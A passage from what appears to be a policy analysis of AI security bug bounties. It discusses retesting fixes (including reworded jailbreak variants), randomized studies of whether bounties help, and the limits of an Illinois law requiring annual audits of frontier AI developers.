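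Retests would show whether the repairs worked. OpenAI plans to have AI agents retest each fix once it is running in the product, and to keep the issue open if the test fails or is inconclusive. It reported that it had to roll back 0.53% of the fixes from its security sprint, and that the sprint's false-positive rate after testing was 0.81%. These rates are encouraging, but OpenAI gave no totals, and a fix can stay in place without stopping the attack. A better measure would be the share of original attacks that still work after the repair. For a jailbreak, the retest should include reworded versions of the attack.

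Companies could also study whether their bounties make any difference. The Effective Altruism Forum post recommends this but acknowledges that the effect may be negligible. A company might open bounties for a randomly chosen set of its products, then compare how many serious flaws its own testers later find in the products with and without bounties. This would avoid much of the selection problem in comparisons between companies, although the results might apply only to that company.

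All these figures would still come from the company, which is the main reason for an outside audit. The institute found no mention of independent review of safety evaluations at any of the nine developers. From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

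An auditor with that access could learn far more than any bounty researcher. But the Illinois audit checks whether a developer has met its obligations under the law, which mainly concern its published safety framework. A developer could pass the audit with hundreds of reported flaws unfixed if its framework sets no deadline for fixing them.
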